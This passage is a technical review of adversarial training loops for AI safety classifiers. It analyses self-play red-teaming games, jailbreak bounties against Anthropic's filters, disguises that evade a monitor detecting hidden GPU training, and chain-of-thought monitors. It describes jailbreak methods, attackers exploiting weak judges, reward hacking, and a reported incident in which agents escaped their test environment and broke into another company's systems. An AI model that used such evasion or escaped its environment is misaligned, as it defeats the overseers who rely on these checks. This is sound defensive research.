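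In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study follow-the-regularized-leader, in which each player picks the strategy that would have maximized its total past payoff minus a regularization term that favours mixed choices. They prove that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even when the players use different regularizers or their payoffs are rescaled, and it extends to networks of pairwise zero-sum games.

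The proof tracks each player's accumulated payoffs. Learning preserves volume in the space of these payoffs, so a ball of starting points can't shrink to a single point. It also keeps a quantity constant (for the circle, the squared radius), which stops the paths from drifting away. Convergence is possible only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice.

Each player's average regret meanwhile falls as 1/t, faster than the best possible worst-case rate in discrete time. Low regret therefore can't show that two learners have settled, but it does guarantee that their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed choice. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such an equilibrium in which players use only options that are always worse than some other option.

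### Damping the circle

With a fixed step size h, the circle becomes an outward spiral. At h = 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.005, and it grows by 37% per turn until x or y reaches 0 or 1. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that gradient descent diverges in a basic game of this kind, where one player minimizes the product xᵀy and the other maximizes it. The paper's motivation was generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones.

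The remedy proposed there is an optimistic update, which uses the last gradient to predict the next. Under the rule in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), each player takes twice its current gradient step and subtracts its previous one. In the game with two disguises, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and at h = 0.05 the distance shrinks by about 27% per turn. The theorem applies when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, the parameters are unconstrained, and both players use optimistic updates. Developers who train the policy and the classifier together could use these updates for both, but the payoffs of deep networks aren't linear in their weights, and outside users won't follow the rule.

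A KL penalty can also damp the circling. Suppose the reference policy uses both disguises equally often. Close to the equilibrium, the penalty has slope 4τ(x − ½), which pulls x back towards ½. It follows from the two update equations that ordinary gradient steps converge locally whenever τ exceeds h. This condition is much weaker than the conditions on τ for full retraining, but it applies only to this small game. If the reference policy preferred one disguise, the penalty would also move the equilibrium.

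This damping relies on a fixed reference policy. If each round measures the KL penalty from the last round's policy, the policy after k rounds depends on the sum of all past rewards, as an earlier section showed. This update rule is follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy-based regularizer, the kind of learner that cycles in the theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues. A moving reference could therefore sustain a cycle that a fixed one would damp. The theorem covers continuous time and zero-sum payoffs, so it gives a reason to test for cycles here but doesn't prove that they occur.

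### From stability to chaos

Larger steps can produce motion that never repeats. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several learners that predict the same outcome, where higher predictions push the outcome down, much as in the one-feature loop. Learner i has influence κᵢ, so the average outcome for an input with features x is (θ₀ − κ₁θ₁ − … − κₙθₙ) · x. Each learner's weights θᵢ are positive and add up to 1. In every round, the learner multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that is smaller where the gradient is larger, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

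For fixed influences, and under some technical conditions, the learners converge to the stable point, which is also optimal in this model, if their learning rates are small enough. With two features and any fixed learning rate, the system becomes Li–Yorke chaotic once the total influence κ is large enough. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together. Adding learners raises the total influence, so a learning rate that is safe for a few learners can fail for many. A single learner with enough influence also makes the system chaotic.

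Their simulation has one learner and two features with variances 3 and 7. If p is the weight on the first feature and h the learning rate, then

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(20h(1 + κ)(p − 0.7)))

The stable value is 0.7. The formula's slope there implies that nearby paths converge only if h(1 + κ) is below about 0.476, so at κ = 14, h must be below about 0.032. The table follows the formula starting from p = 0.2. Piliouras and Yu simulated the last row, and the other rows apply the same formula.

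| Learning rate h at κ = 14 | Behaviour of p |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Rises smoothly to 0.7 |
| 0.03 | Swings around 0.7 and slowly converges |
| 0.04 | Ends up alternating between about 0.46 and 0.94 |
| 0.05 | Irregular: 0.2, 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, … |

The irregular behaviour persisted when they estimated the gradients from random samples, and the squared error also fluctuated irregularly. Each round, the formula changes log(p/(1 − p)) by −20h(1 + κ)(p − 0.7). These changes must nearly cancel for p to stay away from 0 and 1, so the long-run average of p still tends to 0.7. An average over many rounds would therefore hide the instability, as it would in matching pennies.

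It is uncertain whether safety classifiers could behave this way. In Piliouras and Yu's model, predictions change the outcomes but not the features, whereas a policy mostly changes the texts it writes. The closest match is a region of texts that the classifier can't tell apart, such as the locksmith stories, where its score affects the share that are harmful. The theorem also doesn't establish how many starting points lead to visibly irregular paths. In the simulated model, doubling 1 + κ halves the highest safe learning rate, so a team whose policy responds more strongly to the classifier should use a lower learning rate.

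## What safety games between language models guarantee and achieve

Several research teams train language models in a game where an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them. Liu and colleagues call their version Self-RedTeam and prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof needs four premises: the payoff is zero-sum, the defender always has a safe answer available, the judge recognizes harm, and training reaches the equilibrium.

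In the theorem, the judge gives an unsafe answer a reward of −1, a safe answer a reward between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal 0. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could lower the average to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the equilibrium average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

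### Safe on average or safe every time

This proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and in that case the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If good safe answers earn 1, the defender could still answer unsafely up to half the time, but only on prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium. On prompts the attacker does send, the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe answers.

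*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. In its game, the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which requires the defender to give a best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0, then every answer the defender might give is safe. This is because a best response uses only answers with the highest reward, which can't be lower than the fallback's.

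This second proof uses neither the attacker nor the zero-sum payoff. Any defender that answers every prompt optimally is safe by the judge's standard, whatever it trained against. The theorem therefore mostly confirms that the reward favors the right behavior. In practice, the attacker is useful for finding prompts that the defender doesn't yet answer optimally.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives unsafe answers rarely instead of never, but the difference hardly matters at Self-RedTeam's KL weight of 0.01. If an unsafe answer's reward is 1 lower than a refusal's, the exact optimum reduces the odds of that answer relative to the refusal by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. MAGIC uses no KL penalty.

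### Where training departs from the theorem

Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee convergence to one. They also acknowledge that their training reward isn't purely zero-sum. Both players earn a bonus for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker earns another for preserving the harmful or harmless intent of the request it rewrites. Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as soft constraints on what each player may do. As the bonuses grow, the game approaches a zero-sum game with hard constraints. They say the theorem applies unchanged to that game.

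The proof doesn't carry over as easily, because it uses an attacker that sends a single harmful prompt and a defender that refuses everything, and the constraints exclude both. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones could replace the one that refuses everything, but only if it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

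AdvGame, a third system, has the same difficulty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that its game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, because the KL penalty gives the defender a single best response to each prompt regardless of the attacker. However, the defender's reward depends on the original request, which the defender never sees, and the paper concedes that ideal behaviour would require knowing it. If the same prompt can come from a harmful request or a harmless one, the best answer depends on how often it comes from each. The attacker influences those frequencies, so the defender's best response depends on the attacker. The game may still have only one equilibrium, but this argument doesn't establish it.

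A safety classifier has no equivalent of the safe fallback. Flagging everything prevents misses but causes false alarms, as in the locksmith region that the classifier can't divide. We can therefore infer little from the equilibrium argument about a classifier in the defender's place.

### Signs that training stops short of equilibrium

The MAGIC experiments use the same judge for training and most of the evaluation, so no attack should succeed in those tests if the defender has reached the theorem's equilibrium. But 19.8% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, succeed against the trained 7-billion-parameter defender. Self-RedTeam's defenders win nearly all their training games on harmlessness, yet 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed against its 7-billion-parameter defender.

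Wen and colleagues tested attackers from various stages of training against defenders from various stages and concluded that the game gradually stabilizes and reaches an equilibrium. At equilibrium, no other attacker could do better than the trained one, yet on 600 requests an untrained model succeeded against the MAGIC defender 10.5% of the time and the trained attacker 9.0%. In a separate test on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, an automated attack allowed repeated attempts succeeded on 54.7%. A different and apparently stricter judge scored both tests, but 54.7% is too high for that to be the likely explanation.

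The game probably settled down because the MAGIC attacker stopped finding weaknesses to exploit. Yu and colleagues' *DACE* experiments support this explanation, since late in training the attacker became less successful against models it had not trained against.

### Three ways to set up the game

All three systems start from ordinary instruction-following models and use both harmful and harmless requests, so that a defender can't win by refusing everything. The table gives each team's own results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training. XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

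| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models defended | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of it without safety training | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B), Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| What training changes | One model in both roles | Separate attacker and defender | Separate attacker and defender |
| Schedule | Both roles learn at every step, for 200 steps | Defender and attacker alternate every 15 steps, until step 200 | Both learn at every step, for up to 1,000 steps |
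| Fixed judge in training | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Judge in evaluation | Mainly WildGuard | Mainly Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
| KL weight τ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Successful WildJailbreak attacks | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 69.6% → 8.5% |
| Successful HarmBench attacks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 31.6% → 4.7% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 94.8% → 96.0% | 94.0% → 94.5% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
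| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.4% → 34.9% | 33.7% → 33.2% | 29.9% → 27.6% |

The systems can't be ranked precisely from these columns, because the judges differ. But the MAGIC and AdvGame papers each tested Self-RedTeam with their own judge, and on this model both found their own defender safer than Self-RedTeam's on every attack collection in the table.

The drawbacks are more visible on other models. MAGIC lowered the AlpacaEval score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1% to 31.0%, and Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's from 24.7% to 21.4%. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to produce enough difficult harmless prompts.

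AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in four ways, the first of which is its payoff. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Gibberish then earns the attacker nothing, so the attacker has to mislead the defender about whether a request is harmful.

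AdvGame also gives the attacker its own parameters. Paulus and colleagues argue that a defender that can be prompted to write attacks is itself unsafe, and that opposite goals interfere with each other when they share parameters. Wen and colleagues also expect a shared model to have conflicting gradients. AdvGame's experiments don't measure the separate effects of the separate attacker and the changed payoff. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and an AdvGame variant that keeps both changes but uses ordinary scored rewards, as Self-RedTeam does. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against the variant and 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam, but the two were also trained with different judges.

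The remaining two changes concern the training signal. AdvGame's judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, since language models tend to be better at comparisons than at consistent scores. And the text used for training comes from a running average of each model's recent parameters, which is meant to stop the players from overreacting to each other's latest move. (Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 the decay rate, which would normally mean that each step keeps 95% of the old average. Their printed formula gives the 95% to the newest parameters instead.)

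### Which parts make a difference

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time.

| Version of AdvGame (Qwen2.5 7B) | Successful HarmBench attacks | Successful WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Text comes from the newest parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% |

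The averaged parameters and the judge that makes comparisons therefore mattered more than training the attacker. But averaging doesn't always prevent instability. In the variant with scored rewards, it raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 22.3% to 55.6%. That variant's training curves also fluctuated much more, though Paulus and colleagues say better tuning might fix this.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, adding the same ordinary conversation data to both. On the 14-billion-parameter model, 37.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. The two methods did almost equally well on DAN, another collection of attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, so the plateau in its training curve was a poor guide to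 how it would handle new attacks.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender also became repetitive, using one tactic for 86.3% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30%. Leaving out the conversation data made the self-play defender safer, at 27.2% on WildJailbreak, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 38.1% to 21.0%.

MAGIC's comparison gives less support for training against an adaptive attacker. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded when the defender trained against a frozen attacker or with no attacker at all, compared with 19.8% in the full game, where both sides trained. However, the defender from the full game answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 91.6% for the frozen attacker and 49.6% for no attacker. Training against an adapting attacker seems to have made this defender refuse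 more selectively but also stop fewer attacks.

### What the judge does not see

All three theoretical arguments define safety by the judge's verdict. How much a fixed judge's errors matter depends on the rest of the reward. In MAGIC, the harm verdict adds or subtracts 1 point and the refusal verdict adds or subtracts half a point. If the original request is harmful, a refusal earns 1.5 points and a harmful answer loses 1.5. If the answer is a story about a locksmith and the judge misses the harmful instructions in it, the story earns 0.5 points. The story counts as safe under the theorem, but refusing is still the best response, so the refusal reward protects the defender from some of the judge's errors.

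Self-RedTeam is more vulnerable because its judge classifies the rewritten prompt, not the original request. If the judge labels the prompt harmless and also misses the instructions in the answer, the harmful story earns the highest possible reward.

The attacker also has no reason to expose harmful answers that the judge mistakenly accepts, because both zero-sum games count them as defeats for the attacker. Deng and colleagues' generator has the opposite incentive. The attacker in either zero-sum game searches for defender mistakes that the judge can detect and tends to avoid those it can't.

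Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had overfit to its judge. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, then evaluated it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. They also found fewer successful attacks when separate judges scored three adaptive attack methods. These results make overfitting to one judge less likely, but two guard models can make the same mistakes.

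The other two papers provide a further check, because both teams evaluated the public Self-RedTeam version of this model with their own judges. The table shows the share of successful attacks before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Attack collection | Original evaluation | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
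| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

Three of the gains appear under every judge, but the gain on DAN disappears under the other two judges. The public version may differ from the runs in the original paper, so the choice of judge may not be the only cause of the missing gain.

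MAGIC's results contain a larger disagreement between judges. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o found almost the same number of harmful answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 77 and 82. After MAGIC training, which used Qwen3Guard as the judge, Qwen3Guard found about 6 and GPT-4o found 43. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gives a finer and stricter signal. Training against Qwen3Guard can't fully explain the gap, because the Self-RedTeam model, which trained against WildGuard, shows a similar one, with about 15 harmful answers by Qwen3Guard's count and 62 by GPT-4o's. MAGIC training roughly halved the number of harmful answers by GPT-4o's count, but almost eliminated them by Qwen3Guard's.

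During AdvGame's training, a judge that scored answers separately gave both players higher rewards than one that compared them, but GPT-4o rated the resulting defender as less safe. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the rewards. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the players may have been exploiting the smaller judge's weaknesses.

### If the judge were retrained too

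If developers had people label the game's conversations after each round and retrained the judge on those labels, the judge would act as the safety classifier in the retraining loop, and the attacker and defender together would act as the policy. The equilibrium theorems would still apply to each judge separately, but a defender that is safe by the standard of round 3's judge may be unsafe by that of round 4's.

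Whether the judges settle would again depend on the sensitivity ε. MAGIC has no KL penalty and its judge gives only verdicts, so it falls outside the earlier bound on ε, and a slight change in the judge could change the defender a lot.

The developers would also have to change the attacker's rewards. Under the present zero-sum rewards, the attacker would produce few harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so retraining would correct little. Rewarding it for such answers would produce more useful data, but someone other than the judge has to confirm that they are harmful. If the judge labelled its own training data, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Paulus and colleagues cite a method that trains a safety judge and a defender together as collaborators. If a shared reward relied on the judge's own verdicts, both models could earn more by the judge becoming more lenient.

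Success in the game would also leave the new data without any of the blunt instructions that the judge already catches. At the equilibrium in Wen and colleagues' theorem, the judge accepts every answer that the defender gives, so any harmful answers in the data would be ones that the judge had missed. The developers would need to keep labelled conversations from earlier rounds so that the judge doesn't lose its ability to recognize blunt instructions.

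## Escalation and diminishing returns over repeated rounds

A team that retrains its classifier every round will usually see good scores on the latest data, whether the loop is settling or escalating. To find out which, the team has to measure how often harmful outputs still get through, how hard an attacker must work to get them through, how many harmless outputs the classifier flags, and how much the classifier costs to run.

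### What to measure each round

The miss rate is most informative when it comes from a freshly trained attacker. In each round, the team freezes the classifier, trains a new attacker against it from the same starting model and with the same budget, and measures the share of the attacker's outputs that are harmful and pass the classifier. An attacker carried over from earlier rounds may have deteriorated, like the MAGIC attacker that ended up less successful than an untrained model. Even a fresh attacker gives only a lower limit on the miss rate, since a stronger one might get more harmful outputs past the classifier.

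The attacker's effort is the number of hours or queries it needs to reach a fixed level of success. The team should also record the quality of the answers the attacker gets, because a disguise that gets past the classifier may make an answer vaguer or less accurate. False alarms should be measured at the threshold in use, since lowering the threshold reduces misses but flags more harmless outputs. Computation includes running the classifier on every output as well as retraining it.

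The table gives invented figures for two versions of the car assistant's filter over three rounds.

| Measure | Settling loop | Escalating loop |
|---|---|---|
| First-round attacks that still work | 80%, 10%, 2% | 80%, 10%, 2% |
| Miss rate against a fresh attacker trained for 50 hours | 40%, 22%, 21% | 40%, 25%, 12% |
| Hours until a fresh attacker first succeeds | 2, 5, 5 | 2, 6, 18 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 1%, 1.2%, 1.2% | 1%, 4%, 12% |
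| Relative cost of running the classifier | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 |

The settling loop levels off by round 3, when a fifth of the attacker's outputs still get through. The escalating loop has a lower miss rate, but its classifier flags about one in eight harmless outputs and costs four times as much to run. The developers may accept that for a while because the attacker's effort has risen ninefold, but false alarms can't keep tripling for many more rounds.

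The success rate of old attacks falls in the same way in both loops, because the classifier has trained on labelled copies of them. It would fall even if each fresh attacker did better than the last. Replaying old attacks can reveal forgetting, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Three rounds of CHASE

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn for three rounds. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, rewrote harmful requests without having seen examples of known attacks. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse the rewrites that worked. As in the other games between language models, the judges stayed fixed, so the results apply to a retrained classifier only by analogy.

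The main measure is a harm score between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores (c + s − 2)/8, where c and s are ratings from 1 to 5 of how convincing and how specific the answer is. The researchers tested each defender against five attack methods left out of training. One of them, PAIR, rewrites its request in response to the defender's refusals.

Stored attacks can overstate how well a defender is protected, as the results for PAIR show. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, none of the stored PAIR attacks succeeded against the defender from round 1. When PAIR generated new attacks against that defender, the defender refused only 11% of the requests, the same share as before training. However, its answers to the new attacks were somewhat less harmful than before training, and different judges scored the stored and new attacks.

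| Measure | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score, five held-out methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Harm score, PAIR alone | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CHASE attacker, share of requests not refused | – | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| CHASE attacker, how convincing the answers are (1–5) | – | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| CHASE attacker, harm score | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

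The gains on held-out methods shrank over three rounds, from 0.207 to 0.110 to 0.047, which Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the game is converging. But a score that can't go below zero must eventually fall by smaller steps, whatever the two models do. Three rounds are also too few to show where the score is heading. It will level off near 0.08 if each gain continues to be about 43% of the one before, but it will approach zero if each round removes 29% of what remains, as the third did.

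The attacker's scores are better evidence than those of the held-out methods, because the attacker adapts to the defender. In each round it trained against the defender from the round before. If the researchers also scored it against that defender, then the second round of hardening reduced the attacker's harm score by only 9%, from 0.24 to 0.22, while it reduced the score of the held-out methods by 40%. On the JailbreakBench requests, the attacker's score fell only from 0.311 to 0.306. The game may well be settling, but at a harm score about twice the 0.115 that the held-out methods suggest. No attacker trained against the final defender, so its weaknesses remain largely unexplored.

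Markasserithodi and colleagues explain the rise in raw success by saying that the harder defender forces the attacker to make more attempts. However, raw success here is the share of requests that the defender didn't refuse, so its refusal rate fell from 49% to 38% to 24% over the rounds. Meanwhile, the answers became vaguer and less convincing. Either the defender learned to respond without revealing much, which would be real progress, or the attacker drifted towards milder requests, which would mean that it had weakened and a fresh attacker might do better. The harm score can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't measure whether the answer still serves the original request.

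All three rounds also continued training the same attacker, and the choice of attacker matters a great deal. When the researchers trained a defender on PAIR's attacks instead, PAIR's harm score fell by 79%, but the score for PAP, which relies on persuasion, fell by only 4%. Training against the CHASE attacker generalized better, but it also had limits. Attacks translated into less common languages scored 0.104 on JailbreakBench after three rounds, up from 0.040 before training. PAIR, which adapts to refusals, accounted for 28% of the total harm score before training and 43% after round 3.

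False-alarm rates from later rounds could have settled the question of escalation, but the figures cover only round 1. The round 1 defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests but 56% of the harmless requests in XSTest, including 92% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The defender refused more of the held-out attacks in each later round, and it may also have refused more harmless requests set in fiction.

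### Five rounds of hiding a training run

A study from a different field followed the defender for longer and did use a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied how a regulator could detect secret training of AI models. Their classifier reads nine signals from a graphics processor once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect whether the chip is training a model. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguises for training runs and retrained the classifier after each round.

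They also held out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the missing one. This simulates evasion of a kind the classifier wasn't trained on. In the table, each range covers the families or variants introduced in that round.

| Round | What the evader tried | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining | Detected when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
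| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as ordinary use of a model | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining disguises | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work out | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Studying the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

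Detection after retraining was 100% in every round, so tracking only familiar disguises would have shown perfect results throughout. Held-out detection improved steadily for four rounds, then dropped sharply when the evader could study the classifier. Averaged over all families, held-out detection was 95.2% without the round-5 disguises and 92.2% with them.

Part of the improvement up to round 4 may come from the test itself. According to the study's appendix, the classifier in each held-out test had trained on the other families from the same and earlier rounds. That meant two families in round 1 but more than a dozen in round 4, some of them closely related to the held-out one. The drop in round 5 may likewise exaggerate the evader's advantage, because only two families used knowledge of the classifier's internals, and holding out one left only one such family to train on. Rahman and Tajdari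 call for more rounds of this kind to find out whether resistance improves or whether an evader with such access can always win.

They conclude from a physical argument that the defender has a structural advantage. Updating a model's weights requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an output. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy per token as ordinary use. An evader can spread out the extra energy use or train less, but can't eliminate it. In terms of Hardt's model, energy use is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the classifier.

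The study doesn't measure how much training an evader loses in each round, though, so the attacker's effort is unknown. The defender's effort did rise, since retraining was enough in the first two rounds but the researchers had to invent new features in rounds 3 and 5. The same people designed both sides, and an outside evader might have tried something else.

A safety classifier for text has no conservation law to rely on, but there too, a disguise may make an attack less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic developers in which a Claude model answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without any disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that obscured requests and answers. Because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises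 that reduce accuracy less.

### Filters in commercial use

Anthropic's filters are the best publicly documented example of a deployed classifier over several generations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the first of them in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using synthetic examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The filters are meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field.

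The developers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 jailbreaks they reported got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

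An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised far fewer false alarms than the earlier version, but participants in the bounty programme never attacked it, so the paper doesn't show how much effort it would take to break.

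The 2026 paper compares four later systems against human attackers. It records a high-risk vulnerability when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refused traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
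| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a combined verdict for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The probe in the last system is a linear classifier that reads internal activations the protected model already computes, so it adds almost nothing to running costs. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier. If the oldest system in the table added about 24% to running costs, as its 2025 counterpart did, the newest adds less than 1%.

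Costs rose by half before they fell, and refusals fell and then rose slightly, so neither has escalated so far. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the drop sound more dramatic than it is, since their own version of the older design refused 0.073%. They also measured the 0.05% during a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Users therefore had no reason to reword anything in response to the new classifier, and the figure describes its performance on traffic shaped by the filters already in place.

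The fall in vulnerabilities is encouraging but rests on small numbers. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. Changes in the bounty programme also complicate the comparison. For the last two systems, the developers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than the rates suggest.

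The time attackers needed to find a flaw shows no clear trend across systems. Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system, and 100 hours on the only one found for its successor. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours each. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. These averages include only successful attackers, so they understate the effort a typical attacker would need.

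Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the third system, using "substantial effort and automated tools", according to the paper. The paper doesn't report how many hours they took. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested versions of the system. A record of how long such experts need to break each generation would be better evidence about escalation than the bounty results, because these experts are closer to the attackers that developers fear most.

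Over these four rounds, the developers did more than retrain the classifier. They also changed what it reads, how its parts fit together and which models it builds on, and these changes probably explain most of the gains. In Hardt's model, a more capable classifier can by itself make a loop easier to settle. Retraining the oldest design on new attacks might have produced very different results. Some failures also lay outside the classifier. In the 2025 trial, one apparent universal jailbreak came from an error in the surrounding software, which retraining would not have fixed.

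### Keeping a monitor out of training

Developers who train the policy themselves can avoid much of the loop by leaving the classifier's score out of the reward and using the classifier only to watch for problems, as a monitor. With the penalty weight λ at 0, the earlier bound λRL/(2τ) gives a sensitivity of 0, so the policy produces the same data whichever monitor is used. Retraining then settles in one round, and the stable monitor is also the optimal one. It may still miss a lot, but training gives the policy no incentive to move towards what it misses.

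This option matters most for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, these monitors can be far more effective than those that see only actions and answers, but researchers worry that changes in training could destroy this advantage. In an experiment by Baker and co-workers, penalizing detected cheating did destroy it.

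OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guidelines recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, the models that help set the reward, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. The policy therefore learns from the actions graders see, and monitors can still read its reasoning.

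Keeping the two apart is difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring.

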